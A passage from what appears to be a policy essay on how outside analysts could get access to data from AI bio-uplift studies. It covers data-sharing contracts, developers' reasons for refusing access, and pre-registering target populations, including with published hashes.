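- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the written report.
- It lets developers see a report early and point out confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable findings.
- It states whether any redactions change the conclusions.

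These terms would suit an analyst who reweights an uplift study, except that they don't cover participants' records. The access SecureBio describes is to AI models, including versions without safety filters. Terms for uplift studies would need to include access to covariates, arms and outcomes, or at least to a service that calculates results from them.

Contracts can protect an analyst's right to publish, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. But an evaluator that relies on a developer for early access to models has little power to insist on such terms, which is another reason to have a separate host with one standard contract for everyone.

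Some terms used in medical data sharing would need changing. YODA's agreement bars analysts from using data in litigation or for commercial gain. A ban on commercial use makes sense, since a rival developer shouldn't get the data. A broad ban on "non-scientific" use could be harmful if it stopped an analyst from telling a regulator that a model had passed its developer's own danger threshold. Vivli has a more useful rule for that situation, which requires researchers who discover a safety problem with a product to report it to Vivli and the data contributor within 24 hours. Uplift analysts could have a similar duty to report to the developer and the relevant authority.

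### Why a developer might refuse

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence. It recommends them "where appropriate", which gives developers wide discretion to refuse.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold data when a study is very small. Ross and colleagues write that repositories shouldn't routinely share data if they can't protect participants, and are particularly concerned about trials with few participants. A developer with ten volunteers could reasonably refuse to deposit their records, but a developer with 200 could not use the same argument to reject a calculation service with a minimum group size.

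Security is a weaker objection to these arrangements than to public release, because analysts don't need chat logs and the host can vet whoever asks. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason to refuse, because outsiders could learn little about how a company built its model from participants' success rates broken down by laboratory experience, although those rates could embarrass the company.

Cost matters more to small research groups than to developers. Vivli's standard workspace is free for a year and then costs $12 a day, so computing is cheap. Researchers should also include in their original budgets the staff time needed to prepare the records, write a guide to the columns and answer questions.

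Developers may also worry that critics will misuse the data. An analyst who wants a frightening number can find the cell with the highest uplift and argue that attackers resemble the people in it. In study B, an analyst could get any answer from 0 to 60 points by choosing the target. This concern is legitimate, but a developer that wants a reassuring number could do the same thing.

### Registering target populations in advance

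Both sides can address that concern by stating their target populations before they see the results. Each analyst would register each profile's share of the target population, the evidence for that share, and how they will define the covariates and treat dropouts. Registering low, central and high estimates of attackers' skill would be sensible, because few people will have much confidence in a single figure.

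Analysts have to register their targets before the results by profile are public, or nobody can tell whether they looked at the results first. The researchers could publish the baseline table when recruitment ends, showing which profiles are in the sample but not how they performed. Analysts would then have a few weeks to register. The host would calculate the uplift for every registered target, including the developer's, and publish the estimates together so that nobody could withhold an inconvenient one.

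Analysts should still be free to try other targets later, since new intelligence may arrive or someone may notice a problem with the original profiles. The host would only need to label those results as exploratory, so that readers know the analyst could have seen earlier results before choosing the target.

A registered plan also needs someone to enforce it. YODA requires researchers to specify their analyses in advance and publishes the approved proposals, but the resulting papers often depart from those plans, most commonly by using fewer trials than requested. A host that runs the registered calculation itself would avoid most of these departures.

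A government could register even a secret target by publishing a hash of the document that states it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and it changes completely if anyone alters the document. A reviewer with security clearance could later confirm that the government used the target it had registered. The document would also have to include a long random number. Without it, anyone could calculate the hash of each possible target until they found a match. If the shares of four profiles were all multiples of 10%, there would be only 286 targets to try.
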